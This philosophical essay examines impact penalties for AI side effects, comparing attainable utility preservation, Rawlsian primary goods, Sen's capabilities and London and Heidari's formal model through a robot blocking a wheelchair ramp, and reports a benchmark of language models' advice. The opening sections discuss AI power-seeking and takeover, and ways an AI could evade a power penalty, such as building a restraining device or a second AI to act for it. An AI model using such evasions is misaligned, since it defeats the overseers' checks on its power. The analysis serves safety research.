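Alex Turner, the lead researcher on AUP, later argued that protecting the AI's attainable utility might protect ours as well. His argument starts from the idea that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want, and that a catastrophe is an event that destroys that ability. Rearranging stars that no one will ever reach, for example, would be a vast physical change but would leave nobody worse off.

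Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is that an AI that optimally pursues a goal different from ours will tend to take power, because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and control. People lose their ability to get what they want because the AI has taken what they needed. If the conjecture is right, an AI with no incentive to gain power also has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. Designers could then protect people by limiting changes in the AI's power, meaning its ability to achieve goals in general, without having to work out who those people are or what they want.

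This argument is reasonable for seizures of power. An AI that took over a town's electricity supply would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on that increase would discourage it. The blocked ramp is different because, if the total in the table is a rough measure of the robot's power, that power is 298 whatever the robot does. But Ben loses access to the clinic, the library, the workplace and the park. The example shows that an AI's attainable utility can stay the same while a person's falls sharply. It doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns catastrophes and describes only a tendency.

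The experiments can't close this gap. They suggest that one agent's prospects at many goals move together, but protecting Ben requires the prospects of two agents to move together. There is little reason to expect that when one of them needs a ramp and the other can move whatever is on it. Turner comes close to conceding the point in an illustration where someone seizes a settlement and keeps its builder out. The occupier still has the option of giving the builder what they want, by leaving and handing the land back, but may never use it.

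Some catastrophes may not involve a gain in power. Critics of the conjecture imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. Turner had allowed for such exceptions, including an AI that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Nobody knows how often disasters come from carelessness rather than the pursuit of power, so it is unclear how much these exceptions matter.

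Measuring power is also difficult. If the only auxiliary goal is for the AI to stay switched on, a very capable AI could build a device that restrains it whenever it pursues that goal, so that its measured prospects stay level while its real power grows. To fix this, Turner proposed using the AI's own task reward as the auxiliary goal and penalising only gains. But then the virus designer would be penalised for reading a biology textbook but not for the pandemic. An AI might also escape the new penalty by building a second AI to act for it, so that its own inaction would make no difference. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), demonstrates AUP's cautious behaviour in toy gridworlds and in environments based on the Game of Life, with agents far less capable than an AI that could use such tricks. Turner has since rejected the assumption that a reward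 function specifies what a trained system will pursue, which makes arguments about optimal behaviour a weaker guide to real systems.

The best defense of the proxy is that it doesn't have to prevent every harm. If the robot never gains much power, people can still stop it and change its instructions. Ben can complain, and the designers can add the ramp to the reward function. A penalty based on Ben's own options would need a model of what Ben can do and might want, and a mistake in that model could cause harm too. AUP needs only the robot's estimates of what it could achieve, and it leaves people able to fix whatever those estimates miss.

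This is a good reason to limit an AI's power, whatever else its designers protect. But it helps Ben less, who stays at home until somebody with authority over the robot listens to him. Starship adjusted its delivery robots' software only after one blocked Emily Ackerman's way.

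## Protecting people's primary goods

Neither earlier penalty accounts for what Ben can do, so he stays at home under both, but a penalty that modelled his abilities and wishes might get them wrong. John Rawls faced a similar problem in comparing the situations of citizens who disagree about how to live, without first deciding who was right. He compared their shares of primary goods, which are all-purpose means. A penalty on losses of these goods would protect people without requiring the AI to guess what they want.

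### From what people want to what citizens need

In 1971 Rawls defined primary goods as things that every rational person wants, whatever else they want. Someone who lives for religion and someone who lives for science can both use more liberty, opportunity and money. Rawls also counted health, vigour, intelligence and imagination as primary goods, but called them natural goods because institutions influence them without directly controlling them. He left these natural goods out when comparing people's shares of primary goods, and much of the later dispute stems from that decision.

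The preface to the revised edition of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) calls the original account of primary goods a serious weakness because it left unclear whether the list of goods depended only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. Rawls chose the ideal and redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate with one another over a complete life.

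On this view, citizens have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand principles of justice and act from them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. Primary goods are things citizens need to use these powers, so wanting something strongly is no longer enough to make it a primary good. For example, citizens need freedom of speech to use the first power and freedom of conscience to use the second.

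Rawls thought that members of a free society would never agree on how to measure happiness or on the worth of different plans of life. He thought they could still agree to compare their situations by things they would all rather have more of, provided that everyone could check who had what. This comparison therefore leaves out how much satisfaction people get from their goods. Even for self-respect, it counts only the social bases, such as publicly recognised equal rights, and not how people feel about themselves.

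Rawls also argued that a measure of capabilities, unlike one of primary goods, would have to take sides on which human ends matter most. Thomas Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, defends Rawls on most points but agrees with Sen that this argument is bad. A list of capabilities can be limited to things nearly everyone needs, such as nourishment and mobility, and a list of resources can also favor particular ways of life (one of Pogge's examples is access to Verdi performances). Neutrality between ways of life is therefore a weak reason to prefer goods to capabilities. The case for goods depends more on how easily others can observe them.

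### What the penalty would track

None of these philosophers was writing about impact penalties, so the formula below is only an illustration of how their ideas might apply to one. Let gᵢₖ be the amount of good k that person i has, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let wₖ be the weight of that good. For n people, the deviation is

d = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ · max(gᵢₖ(s′) − gᵢₖ(s), 0)

Here s′ is the baseline state and s is the state after the AI's action. Like relative reachability, the formula counts only losses, but it measures them in people's goods rather than in reachable states. Because it treats each good separately, the AI can't offset taking away someone's vote by paying them.

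Rawls's later list has five kinds of goods. The examples of losses are made up.

| Primary good | A loss that an AI might cause |
|---|---|
| Basic rights and liberties | It wrongly strikes a voter off the electoral roll |
| Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation | It rejects every job applicant from one district |
| Powers of offices and positions of responsibility | It takes decisions that belong to an elected committee |
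| Income and wealth | It cancels a pension payment |
| Social bases of self-respect | It treats one group of citizens as having lesser rights |

Most of these losses leave a record someone can check. The AI doesn't need to know what the pensioner meant to buy, and it can't shrink the penalty by persuading the pensioner to be content with less. A penalty on lost satisfaction would have both problems. It would also give extra protection to people with expensive tastes, whom even a small loss might make miserable. Sen accepts that Rawls's measure avoids this last problem.

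This use of the index departs from Rawls in two ways. His principles apply to a society's main institutions and to typical positions within them, not to named individuals. He warned that intuitions about sharing goods among people we know may be a poor guide to designing a society, and the reverse may also be true. His index also covers what people can expect over a complete life, whereas an impact penalty has to use what people hold now. Blocking a ramp for one of the roughly 29,000 days in an eighty-year life would hardly affect a lifetime index, even if the index included ramps. The index probably suits an AI that acts like an institution, such as one that allocates benefits across a country, better than a robot at a gate.

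### The weights

Someone must also choose how much weight each primary good gets. Rawls limited this problem by making basic liberties equal for everyone and giving them priority, so nobody has to work out how much money a liberty is worth. He needed weights for the other goods only for the least advantaged group, because his theory judges economic inequalities by how that group fares. People with little authority also tend to have little income, which makes the weighting easier. To set the remaining weights, Rawls proposed asking which combination of goods a representative member of the group would rationally prefer, and he admitted that this relied on intuition.

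An impact penalty that protects everyone can't use most of these shortcuts. The priority of liberty is especially hard to express as a weight. Suppose an action affects one person and removes a liberty with a weight of 0.5, and β is 10. The penalty is 5, so the AI will take the action if it raises the task reward by 6. A designer who agreed with Rawls would have to forbid such actions and use the penalty only for the other goods.

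Capabilities need weights too, however, so the need for weights isn't a reason to prefer them to primary goods. Sen wrote that indexing basic capabilities raises a serious problem, similar in many ways to the one Rawls had in indexing primary goods. He suggested ranking bundles of capabilities as far as people's preferences broadly agree, and settling the rest by a society's conventions about what matters more.

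### Sen's objection

Sen criticised primary goods in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024). He began with a disabled person who has the same goods as everyone else. Rawls's principle for economic inequalities gives this person neither more nor less because of the disability. Rawls had defended setting such hard cases aside because pity and anxiety about people distant from us can distract our moral judgement. Sen replied that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

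The problem extends beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and their body size, since a larger person needs more food and cloth. Sen thought an index of primary goods might be quite a good measure of advantage if people were all very similar. Because they differ so much, he called judging by goods alone "a partially blind morality". He used the word "fetishism" for the underlying error of treating goods as if they were themselves the advantage, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person.

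The same good can be more useful to one person than to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bicycle, which provides transport for most people but not for a person without legs. Later writers call the features of the person, society or surroundings that make this difference conversion factors, and Sen later modeled the idea formally. Conversion can disadvantage someone twice. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) draws from Sen's lecture, a disabled person with an average income has to spend part of it on a wheelchair, and can then go only to places that a wheelchair can enter.

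Sen argued that adding a measure of happiness to the index wouldn't fix it. The disabled person might be as happy as anyone else because they have a cheerful temperament, expect little from life or hope for a reward after death. If we still think this person has a claim to help with getting about, the claim can't rest on a lack of goods or happiness. Sen concluded that it rests on a lack of basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, feed oneself properly and take part in community life.

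The argument depends on that judgement about the cheerful person, and someone who rejects the judgement can continue to focus on goods and happiness. Few people would reject it in a case like Ben's, because the robot would still have shut him in even if he shrugged and read a book whenever he found the ramp blocked.

Sen presented his proposal as an extension of Rawls's approach that shifts attention from goods to what goods do for people. *Sen's Capability Critique* (Lowry, 2018) explains the difference by noting that a theory must be able to recognize an inequality before it can help decide whether the inequality is unfair. Similarly, an impact penalty can use β to multiply a loss only after d has measured it.

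### The ramp under a simple index

If the robot moves the materials to the ramp, Ben keeps his income, wealth, job and all his legal rights. Freedom of movement is on Rawls's list, but if the index treats it as a legal liberty, Ben still has it, because nobody has forbidden him to go out. Ana loses nothing either. The deviation is therefore 0 for both the ramp and the shed, so the robot blocks the ramp, just as it would with no penalty.

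Under the earlier penalties, a high enough β at least made the robot do nothing, but here no β has any effect. If the shed's owner charged the residents a small storage fee, the index would even push the robot towards blocking the ramp, because the fee would lower their wealth and the blocked ramp would not.

A robot that predicted further ahead might notice that Ben will lose wages if he can't get to work. It would then have a reason to use the shed, but not if Ben worked from home or lived on a pension. In either case, it would give no weight to his visits to the clinic, the library and the park.

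### Rawls's replies

Rawls replied in his later work that the index of primary goods does take account of basic capabilities. He had chosen the goods by asking what people with the two moral powers need to remain free and equal citizens, so the list already reflects a relation between goods and persons. This is a fair answer to the charge of fetishism as it applies to the choice of goods, but two people with equal goods still get the same score, however differently they can use them.

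Rawls also argued that the index of primary goods is more flexible than Sen supposed, at least for people whose needs and abilities lie within what he called the normal range. Some people are better than others at judging impartially, for example, and may be more likely to become judges. Rawls saw no need to measure such differences as long as everyone has the same basic rights and a fair chance to train and use their abilities. He also thought it was impossible in practice to measure the full range of people's capabilities scientifically.

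Illness and accidents can bring people below the minimum for a time. Rawls left their needs to the legislature, which can find out how common each illness is and what treatment costs. The index allows for this because it leaves many details open and because income and wealth include public services and public goods, such as health care and clean air. It also measures expectations, so two people can have the same expectation of health care over their lives even if one falls ill and receives far more of it. Rawls considered treatment that returns people to their normal lives very urgent.

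Rawls set aside people with disabilities so grave that they could never be contributing members of society. He thought it obvious that we have duties to them, but did not know how far his theory could cover them. He wrote that if Sen could work out a plausible view of such cases, it might be included in the theory or added to it.

Ben doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. He has both moral powers, he has somewhere to work, and he isn't waiting to recover from an illness. Whether he can take a full part in society depends largely on the ramp. Some writers on disability would say that this is typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* describes a revised conception of disability as human variation that current social norms and infrastructure accommodate poorly. If that is right, a robot can push someone out of the normal range by putting down building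 materials, and an index that assumes everyone is within that range won't reflect the change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen similarly feared that a society that works out justice for the normal case first may end up with a structure that permanently excludes the other cases.

Rawls's replies are more useful to the people who write the list for an impact penalty than to the robot. A legislature that followed his reasoning might well decide that residents need a step-free way out of their homes and provide one as a public service. The robot would then lose reward for blocking it. Where no legislature has done so, the robot would still receive no penalty for blocking a step-free exit.

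### Pogge's reply

Pogge argues that Sen's objection works mainly against crude measures such as income. A better measure can include public goods, so that a high crime rate or polluted air reduces what people have. It can also deduct the usual cost of using a good. A person whose best option is to sell fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse off than one who can do the same work in San Diego for $900, because heating and warm clothes cost more than the extra $10.

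On Pogge's view, a resource measure can deduct the cost of the Alaskan's coat because anyone living there would need one. It can't deduct the cost of Ben's wheelchair for that reason, because it defines people's shares by standard human needs and ignores their individual features. Pogge thinks the real disagreement between the two sides is whether to take those features into account, once one sets aside needs that everybody has at some stage of life and disadvantages that society has caused.

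He still has an answer for many disabled people. The standard needs must not be only those of the majority, and he notes that someone who has difficulty walking may depend heavily on wheelchair-accessible buildings and transport. If a city's traffic signals are visible but not audible, its institutions treat blind people worse than others, and it could make up for this by giving them free guide dogs. If the signals are also audible, justice may not require the dogs, even though blind people may still find it harder to get around than sighted people.

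Pogge does not apply this reply to the ramp, but it gives the right result there if the designers choose the right item. If they add "a way out of the building" to the list, the loss is zero, because Ana can still leave and the building still has a way out by the standard of a person who walks. If they instead add "a step-free way out of the building", with a weight of 0.2, blocking the ramp reduces this good from 1 to 0 for both residents, so d is 0.2, while using the shed leaves d at 0. The robot then chooses the shed for every β above 0.5, and no β is so high that it stops working.

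Critics object that Pogge relies on capabilities without admitting it, because to know that visible signals favour some people over others, one must know what blind people can do with them. Pogge replies that any sensible list of resources depends on knowing what human beings need, but that the final comparison is still between the resources people have. This may not satisfy philosophers who want to know why the resources matter, but it helps designers, because people can work out who needs what when they write the list, and the robot never has to collect information about Ben's body or his plans.

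The drawback is that somebody has to think of the ramp beforehand, just as somebody would have had to think of the extra auxiliary goal to protect it under attainable utility. But one list of public resources could serve many robots and tasks. A robot can also spoil a resource without removing it. If it parks a noisy generator beside a crossing, the audible signal still works, so nothing on the list has been lost, but a blind pedestrian can no longer hear when to cross.

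Pogge and Sen also disagree about how much society owes to people whose disadvantages it did not cause. Pogge thinks a woman disabled by a childhood traffic accident has a stronger claim on society than one with an equivalent disability that has no social cause. An impact penalty can leave that question open, because it covers only changes that the AI makes. The robot that blocked Ben's ramp would be penalized for it regardless of why he can't walk.

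The penalty still has to measure how much each person loses, and here the resource measure gives Ana and Ben the same loss. This is partly reasonable, since Ana may break a leg, and either of them may have a visitor who uses a wheelchair. But if the robot had to block either Ben's ramp for the afternoon or one at a similar building where everyone can manage the stairs and nobody is expecting visitors, the penalty would be the same for both.

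## Protecting what people are able to do and be

The capability approach measures what Ana and Ben can each actually do with the resources around them, whereas a list of public resources assigns them the same loss. An impact penalty that targets capabilities would protect the range of lives open to a person, so designers have to decide which parts of that range matter.

### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, holding a job or spending the afternoon in a library. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen's standard example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two may be in the same nutritional state, but only the person who is fasting has chosen not to eat. They would look identical in a record of functionings alone, but their capabilities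 differ because the person who is fasting could eat.

Ben might stay in one afternoon to finish a novel and another because building materials are blocking the ramp. A robot that measured its impact by watching where people go couldn't tell these afternoons apart. If it blocked the ramp on a day when Ben meant to stay in anyway, it would record no impact on him.

A person can lack a real opportunity to do something even when nothing prohibits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. She is formally free to vote but lacks the capability. Likewise, Ben keeps his legal freedom of movement when the robot blocks the ramp, which is why a simple index of primary goods showed no loss.

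Opportunities also have to be compatible with each other. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a poor single parent can take a job with long hours and a commute, or stay at home and look after her children properly, but she can't do both. Her capability set is therefore a list of combinations of functionings, from which she can choose one.

### Conversion factors

What someone can do with a resource depends on conversion factors, which writers on capabilities usually sort into three groups. Personal factors include health, strength and reading skills. Social factors include laws, customs and who has power over whom. Environmental factors include climate, roads and buildings. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) points out that a bicycle greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands, which has good cycle paths, but may be nearly useless in a desert.

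They argue that anyone assessing an AI tool should start from conversion factors, because engineers find it hard to turn broad principles such as autonomy into things to check. This advice suits work on side effects especially well, because an AI can change a conversion factor without touching anything that anybody owns. For example, a robot might park a noisy generator beside an audible crossing signal, making the signal harder to hear.

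### A formal model of what a person can do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned these ideas into a mathematical model of how AI systems affect people. It covers people who never use the system, such as a job applicant whom screening software rejects, so it can also cover Ben. Its basic equation, adapted from Sen, is

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x lists the person's resources, including money, goods and information. The letter s stands for social conditions, such as infrastructure and customs, and not for a state as in the earlier formulas. The letter c stands for the person's own characteristics, such as leg strength or the ability to read. The function f is a pattern of use, meaning what the person does with all of this. The result, b, is a functioning vector, a list with one entry for each thing the person ends up doing or being.

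A person can choose x from the set X of resources they are able to obtain, and f from the set F of patterns of use open to them. In the short run, they can't choose s or c. The capability set Q contains every functioning vector they could bring about:

Q = {f(x; s, c) : x in X, f in F}

Some of these vectors describe terrible lives. London and Heidari therefore add a function r, which rates a vector on each of a set of fundamental capabilities, and a threshold θ, which gives the minimum acceptable level of each one. They take Martha Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, affiliation and play, as their example. The vectors that meet every minimum form the set

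Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

The same vector has to meet every minimum. If there are minimums for income and for time with one's children, the single parent's Q* is empty, even though she could meet either minimum separately. Scheduling software could cause this just by moving her shift to the evening.

### The minimum and the life plan

London and Heidari set two conditions that any interaction with a person must meet to be morally permissible. They define an interaction as anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, s or c.

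Condition 1 can be called the minimum condition. It requires that the interaction not empty Q*, so that afterwards the person still has at least one way to live that meets every minimum.

Their Condition 2, the life-plan condition, uses the person's own values. A function v scores each functioning vector on each of the person's life goals, as they would see them after informed reflection. The person's best available plans, M, are the vectors in Q that no other vector beats, where beating means doing at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The condition is that

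for every b in M, there is some b′ in Q_new with v(b′) ≥ v(b)

where Q_new is the capability set after the interaction. Each of the person's best plans must survive or have a replacement that is at least as good on every goal.

Suppose somebody has two goals, a career and a family life, and two best plans. Plan A scores 8 for career and 3 for family, and plan B scores 5 and 7. An AI system then makes plan B impossible but opens up plan C, which scores 9 and 6. The life-plan condition fails because C is worse than B for family life, even though the person would be better off if the scores could be added, since C totals 15 and B totals 12.

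Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, calls this way of comparing lives a dominance partial ordering. It ranks one life above another only if the first is better in some respect and worse in none, and leaves other pairs unranked. Sen was untroubled by these gaps: "There is no great failure in the inability to babble." Under an impact penalty, the gaps mean that an AI can't make up for damage to one part of a person's life by improving another, unless, by the person's own values, the exchange leaves every goal at least as well served.

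The conditions protect against different wrongs. Suppose a thief takes all the food from the house of someone who is fasting. The life-plan condition holds, because the person's best plan was not to eat and they can still follow it. But the minimum condition fails, because they can no longer be adequately nourished. Conversely, someone who loves their job can work such long hours that they fall below the minimum for leisure. Their Q* isn't empty, since they could work less. If an employer's system forced them to take time off, the minimum condition would hold but the life-plan condition would fail.

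### Options that a person can lose

Neither condition is about the size of Q, so an interaction can remove many options and still be permissible. London and Heidari give several reasons for this. Q* represents a minimum to which everyone is entitled, and having more ways to meet it doesn't necessarily make someone's life go better. People also give up options in exchange for something they want more, as when somebody takes a full-time job and can no longer go fishing on weekdays. And many options in Q are trivial.

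This offers an answer to the problem of the bricks, since nobody's minimum or life plan depends on exactly where the bricks lie. Relative reachability needed a distance measure to treat moving a brick a few inches as minor. Here r and v serve that purpose, but someone still has to supply them.

London and Heidari draw a similar line between weak and meaningful benefits. A benefit is weak if it improves Q only according to the person's everyday preferences, which may have little to do with their considered values. Their example is a voice-controlled speaker that saves people from reaching for a phone to play music. A meaningful benefit improves either Q*, as measured by r, or the person's best plans, as measured by v. A new set of options improves on the old one if it has an option at least as good as each old option and, for at least one old option, a better one. A system that helps a small-business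 owner build software they could never have afforded would provide a meaningful benefit if the business is central to their life plan.

London and Heidari worry that almost any product offers a weak benefit to somebody, and that sellers can exaggerate its importance. The distinction between weak and meaningful benefits also applies to losses. A cleaning robot that unplugs the speaker has usually removed only a convenience. If the owner is blind and uses the speaker to call for help, the loss may be meaningful. London and Heidari point out that relying on a system for something essential makes a person vulnerable to its faults, however ordinary the system looks.

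However, both conditions can hold even when a person has only one option left. Suppose an AI system replaces everything the person could have done, including plans A and B, with plan D, which scores 9 for career and 7 for family. D is at least as good as A and B on both goals, so if it also meets the minimums, both conditions hold. London and Heidari write that it is for the person to decide among their best plans, but their formula doesn't guarantee that more than one will remain.

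The life-plan condition also doesn't protect second-best plans. If Ben most wants to spend his time at the library, a robot could block his access to the park without violating the condition. He would notice the loss if the library closed or he changed his mind. The formal model doesn't capture this because it treats a person's values as fixed and covers only the moment of the interaction.

### Blocking the ramp

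Suppose Ben can visit any combination of his four places in a day. That gives 16 combinations, from staying at home to visiting all four. He needs regular treatment, and adequate health care is the only minimum in this example. If he can get treatment only at the clinic, his Q* consists of the eight combinations that include the clinic.

Putting the materials on the ramp changes the infrastructure, which is part of s, but not Ben's resources or his body. His Q shrinks from 16 combinations to one, staying at home without treatment, and his Q* is empty, so the minimum condition fails. Ana faces the same change in s, but she can still go wherever she likes because her c is different. Putting the materials in the shed affects neither of them.

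Now suppose a nurse can treat Ben at home. Even with the ramp blocked, he can get adequate care, so the minimum condition holds. Whether the life-plan condition holds depends on his goals. If he wants to stay healthy and finish a book that he can only work on at the library, his best plans all include treatment and going to the library. The blocked ramp rules out all of these plans, and nothing he can do at home is as good, so the life-plan condition fails.

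If Ben could write the book just as well at home, both conditions would hold and the robot could shut him in. Few people would call that harmless. A designer could avoid this result by adding minimums for, say, affiliation or play, which someone who can't leave the building may well not meet. The designer could also count "staying in by choice" and "staying in because the ramp is blocked" as different functionings, just as fasting differs from starving. That only helps if Ben's goals or the list of minimums give weight to the difference.

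The answer also depends on how long a period Q covers. London and Heidari call the choice of time span ethically significant but leave it open. If the robot doesn't clear the ramp until the next morning, Ben has no way to get to the clinic that afternoon but plenty of ways that month. The right period depends on how long the person can go without the functioning, so a month is reasonable for a routine check-up but dangerous for dialysis.

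Unlike reachability, this measure depends on whether Ben can get the ramp cleared, rather than on whether the robot is able to clear it. Information is a resource, so the robot could give Ben a way to do this by displaying a phone number. If a call reliably brought someone to clear the ramp within five minutes, Ben would have a way out and his Q* would not be empty.

### Constraint or penalty

London and Heidari compare a person's options before and after an interaction. A designer could instead compare the person's options afterward with any of the three baselines, such as what the person could have done had the robot stayed still. The designer could then include the conditions in the robot's decision as a constraint or a penalty.

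With a constraint, the robot considers only actions that meet both conditions for everyone affected, and picks the one with the highest task reward. In the gate example, if Ben needs the clinic or the library, the constraint rules out the ramp, so the robot uses the shed and earns 0.9. There is no β to tune, and raising the reward for using the ramp to 100 would not change the robot's choice.

A penalty needs numbers. One simple version, which is only an illustration, is

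d = (1/n) · Σᵢ (w₁ · Eᵢ + w₂ · Lᵢ)

Eᵢ is 1 if the action empties person i's Q* and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the share of that person's best plans that the action removes without leaving anything as good. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and two residents, the ramp gives these results:

| Ben's situation | Minimum condition | Life-plan condition | d for the ramp | Robot uses the shed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at the clinic, book at the library | Fails | Fails | 0.75 | β is above 0.13 |
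| Treatment at home, book at the library | Holds | Fails | 0.25 | β is above 0.4 |
| Treatment at home, book at home | Holds | Holds | 0 | Never |

The shed has a deviation of 0 in every row, so no β is high enough to stop the robot from working.

The constraint is closer to the theory than a penalty is. London and Heidari object to putting every part of a life on a single scale, because this implies that any part can be traded away. A penalty allows such trades. With β at 1 and treatment at home, the robot would block the ramp for a task reward of 1.2 but not for 1.0.

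A strict constraint has its own trouble in a crowded street. A delivery robot that holds somebody up for ten seconds may make them miss a bus, and with it a job interview. Among thousands of passers-by, nearly any movement might spoil someone's best plan, so the robot would stand still. London and Heidari don't say how to rank the claims of different people. A sensible compromise would be to make the minimum condition a constraint and the life-plan condition a penalty, although this departs from their view that both are necessary. (A separate rule has to cover people whose Q* is already empty, since nothing can empty it again.)

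London and Heidari warn against putting their formal model into computer-readable form and automating compliance with it. They write that this is not the model's intended use at present, and that they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties. They offer it as a shared vocabulary for specialists in AI and in ethics. Fourie (2025) takes a similar position on AI policy in *Deciding How to Respond*, which bases a framework partly on freedom as capability but leaves the decisions to structured deliberation instead of technical calculation.

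The conditions are hard to apply to the ramp because the robot would need to know about Ben's treatment, his book and the least anyone should have to accept. Ben may not want a building contractor's robot to hold his medical details. If the robot guesses his goals wrongly, it may also restrict him for the sake of a life he doesn't want, which London and Heidari class as unjustified paternalism.

People could still apply the conditions when they design the robot. A team that asked residents which conversion factors they depend on would soon hear about the ramp, and could write a rule against leaving loads on step-free routes. This rule would be much like the item that corrected the resource measure in Ben's case, and the robot could follow it without knowing anything about him. But no team will think of everything, so it would help if the robot could reliably recognize unlisted conversion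 factors.

### Do current models notice conversion factors?

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tests whether language models recognize conversion factors that users leave unstated. It contains 400 short messages from fictional people asking for help. Each message draws on conditions that United Nations agencies or Human Rights Watch have documented, such as statelessness, debt bondage or a clinic six hours away on foot. The messages hint at what the person can't do without stating it. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. An Afghan reader correctly recognized that the Taliban had barred her from school.

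That reader was one of 57 people from 37 countries who checked a random sample of 200 messages. They identified the hidden situation in 94.5% of the messages, so the clues are usually enough for someone who knows the place. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was also one of the 15 language models tested, then graded all the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows a selection of the scores. "Feasibility", which Iranmanesh and colleagues call Capability, is whether the person could carry out the advice. Higher safety scores mean less risk for someone who follows the advice.

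| Model | Grasp of the situation | Feasibility | Tone | Physical safety | Social safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 3.08 | 2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.62 |

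All 15 models scored higher for understanding the situation than for giving feasible advice, by 24% on average. One message comes from an undocumented Afghan girl whom traffickers force to beg in Tehran. She writes that "the mister" takes all her money, and asks how to send some to her family. DeepSeek-V4 suggested hiding a little before he takes it, and Gemini 3 Flash suggested negotiating with him. GPT-5.5 advised going to the transit police, who might well detain her. The replies mostly reflected that someone was exploiting her, but they recommended things she could not safely do. In London and Heidari's terms, the advice suited someone with a larger Q than hers.

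Grasp and feasibility have separate grading rules, and a 4 on one may be harder to earn than a 4 on the other, so the 24% figure doesn't mean that models forget a quarter of what they have understood. Comparisons between models on the same scale are more reliable, and they show quick progress. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 4.17 for feasibility, against 2.75 for GPT-5.5, and its gap was only 5%. The test leaves out the strongest models now available, which may do better still.

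Safety improved less, and no model averaged above 3.08 across the two safety scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on safety than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite giving much more feasible advice. The grading may partly explain the low scores, because the judge assessed safety using the full hidden background, including dangers that nobody could have inferred from the message. The scores are still a concern for anyone who would act on the advice, particularly because the stronger models also sounded more caring. The gap between tone and safety scores was 1.68 points for GPT-6.1-Sol and 0.34 for LFM2-24B.

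The benchmark includes few cases like Ben's. Of its 400 scenarios, 341 concern laws, customs or people with power over the writer, while only 24 concern missing infrastructure and nine concern physical or mental conditions. On the infrastructure scenarios, the models averaged 3.32 for grasp and 2.61 for feasibility, both somewhat below their averages for scenarios about laws and public policy.

The pattern of mistakes matters more for impact penalties than the exact scores. If an AI assumes people have options they don't, it will underestimate the harm it does them. A robot might conclude that Ben's Q* isn't empty because he can use the back door, ask a neighbour or call the building's manager. Its penalty would then be zero, even though the back door has steps, the neighbour is at work and the manager doesn't answer. The robot would also have less information than the models in the test,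 because their users had written to them, while Ben may never speak to the robot.

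## How to value a set of options

Even an AI that knew exactly which options people have would need a rule for comparing sets of options. For example, it would need to determine whether losing access to a clinic is worse than losing access to both a park and a library. Economists have studied such rules for decades as measures of freedom of choice. They call any set of options a menu, including a set of jobs or ways of getting to work.

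### Counting the options

The simplest rule is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, an article that first appeared in 1990, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions has to rank menus this way. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out the conditions and a short proof:

- **Simple anonymity:** all menus with only one item offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
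- **Simple strict monotonicity:** a menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- **Simple independence:** adding the same new item to two menus, or removing a shared item from both, never changes how they rank.

Together, these conditions rank menus only by the number of items they contain. Take four items, a, b, c and d. By anonymity, {a} ties with {c}, and adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, although they share no items. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same size tie. By monotonicity, {a, b} ranks above {a}, and adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. Larger menus therefore always rank above smaller ones.

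Relative reachability is close to this rule. If chance plays no part and γ is 1, its penalty is the fraction of all states that the agent can no longer reach.

Foster relaxed the conditions to find out which matters most. If a second item may leave freedom unchanged instead of always adding to it, the only new ranking allowed is one in which all menus tie. If independence also applies only to adding items, not to removing them, the possible rules are those that count items up to some ceiling and ignore the rest. (London and Heidari's minimum condition resembles a count with a ceiling of one, except that it counts only lives that meet every minimum.) Anonymity is therefore the decisive condition, because once all one-item menus tie, the ranking cannot reflect the quality of the items.

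Counting also requires deciding what a separate option is. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, recall Pattanaik and Xu's own example of this problem, adding a red car to a menu that already has a blue one. The red car raises the count by one, as a train would. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare a menu of ten ways of walking to work with a menu of one way of walking and one of cycling. The first menu is five times as long, but many people would say the second offers more choice.

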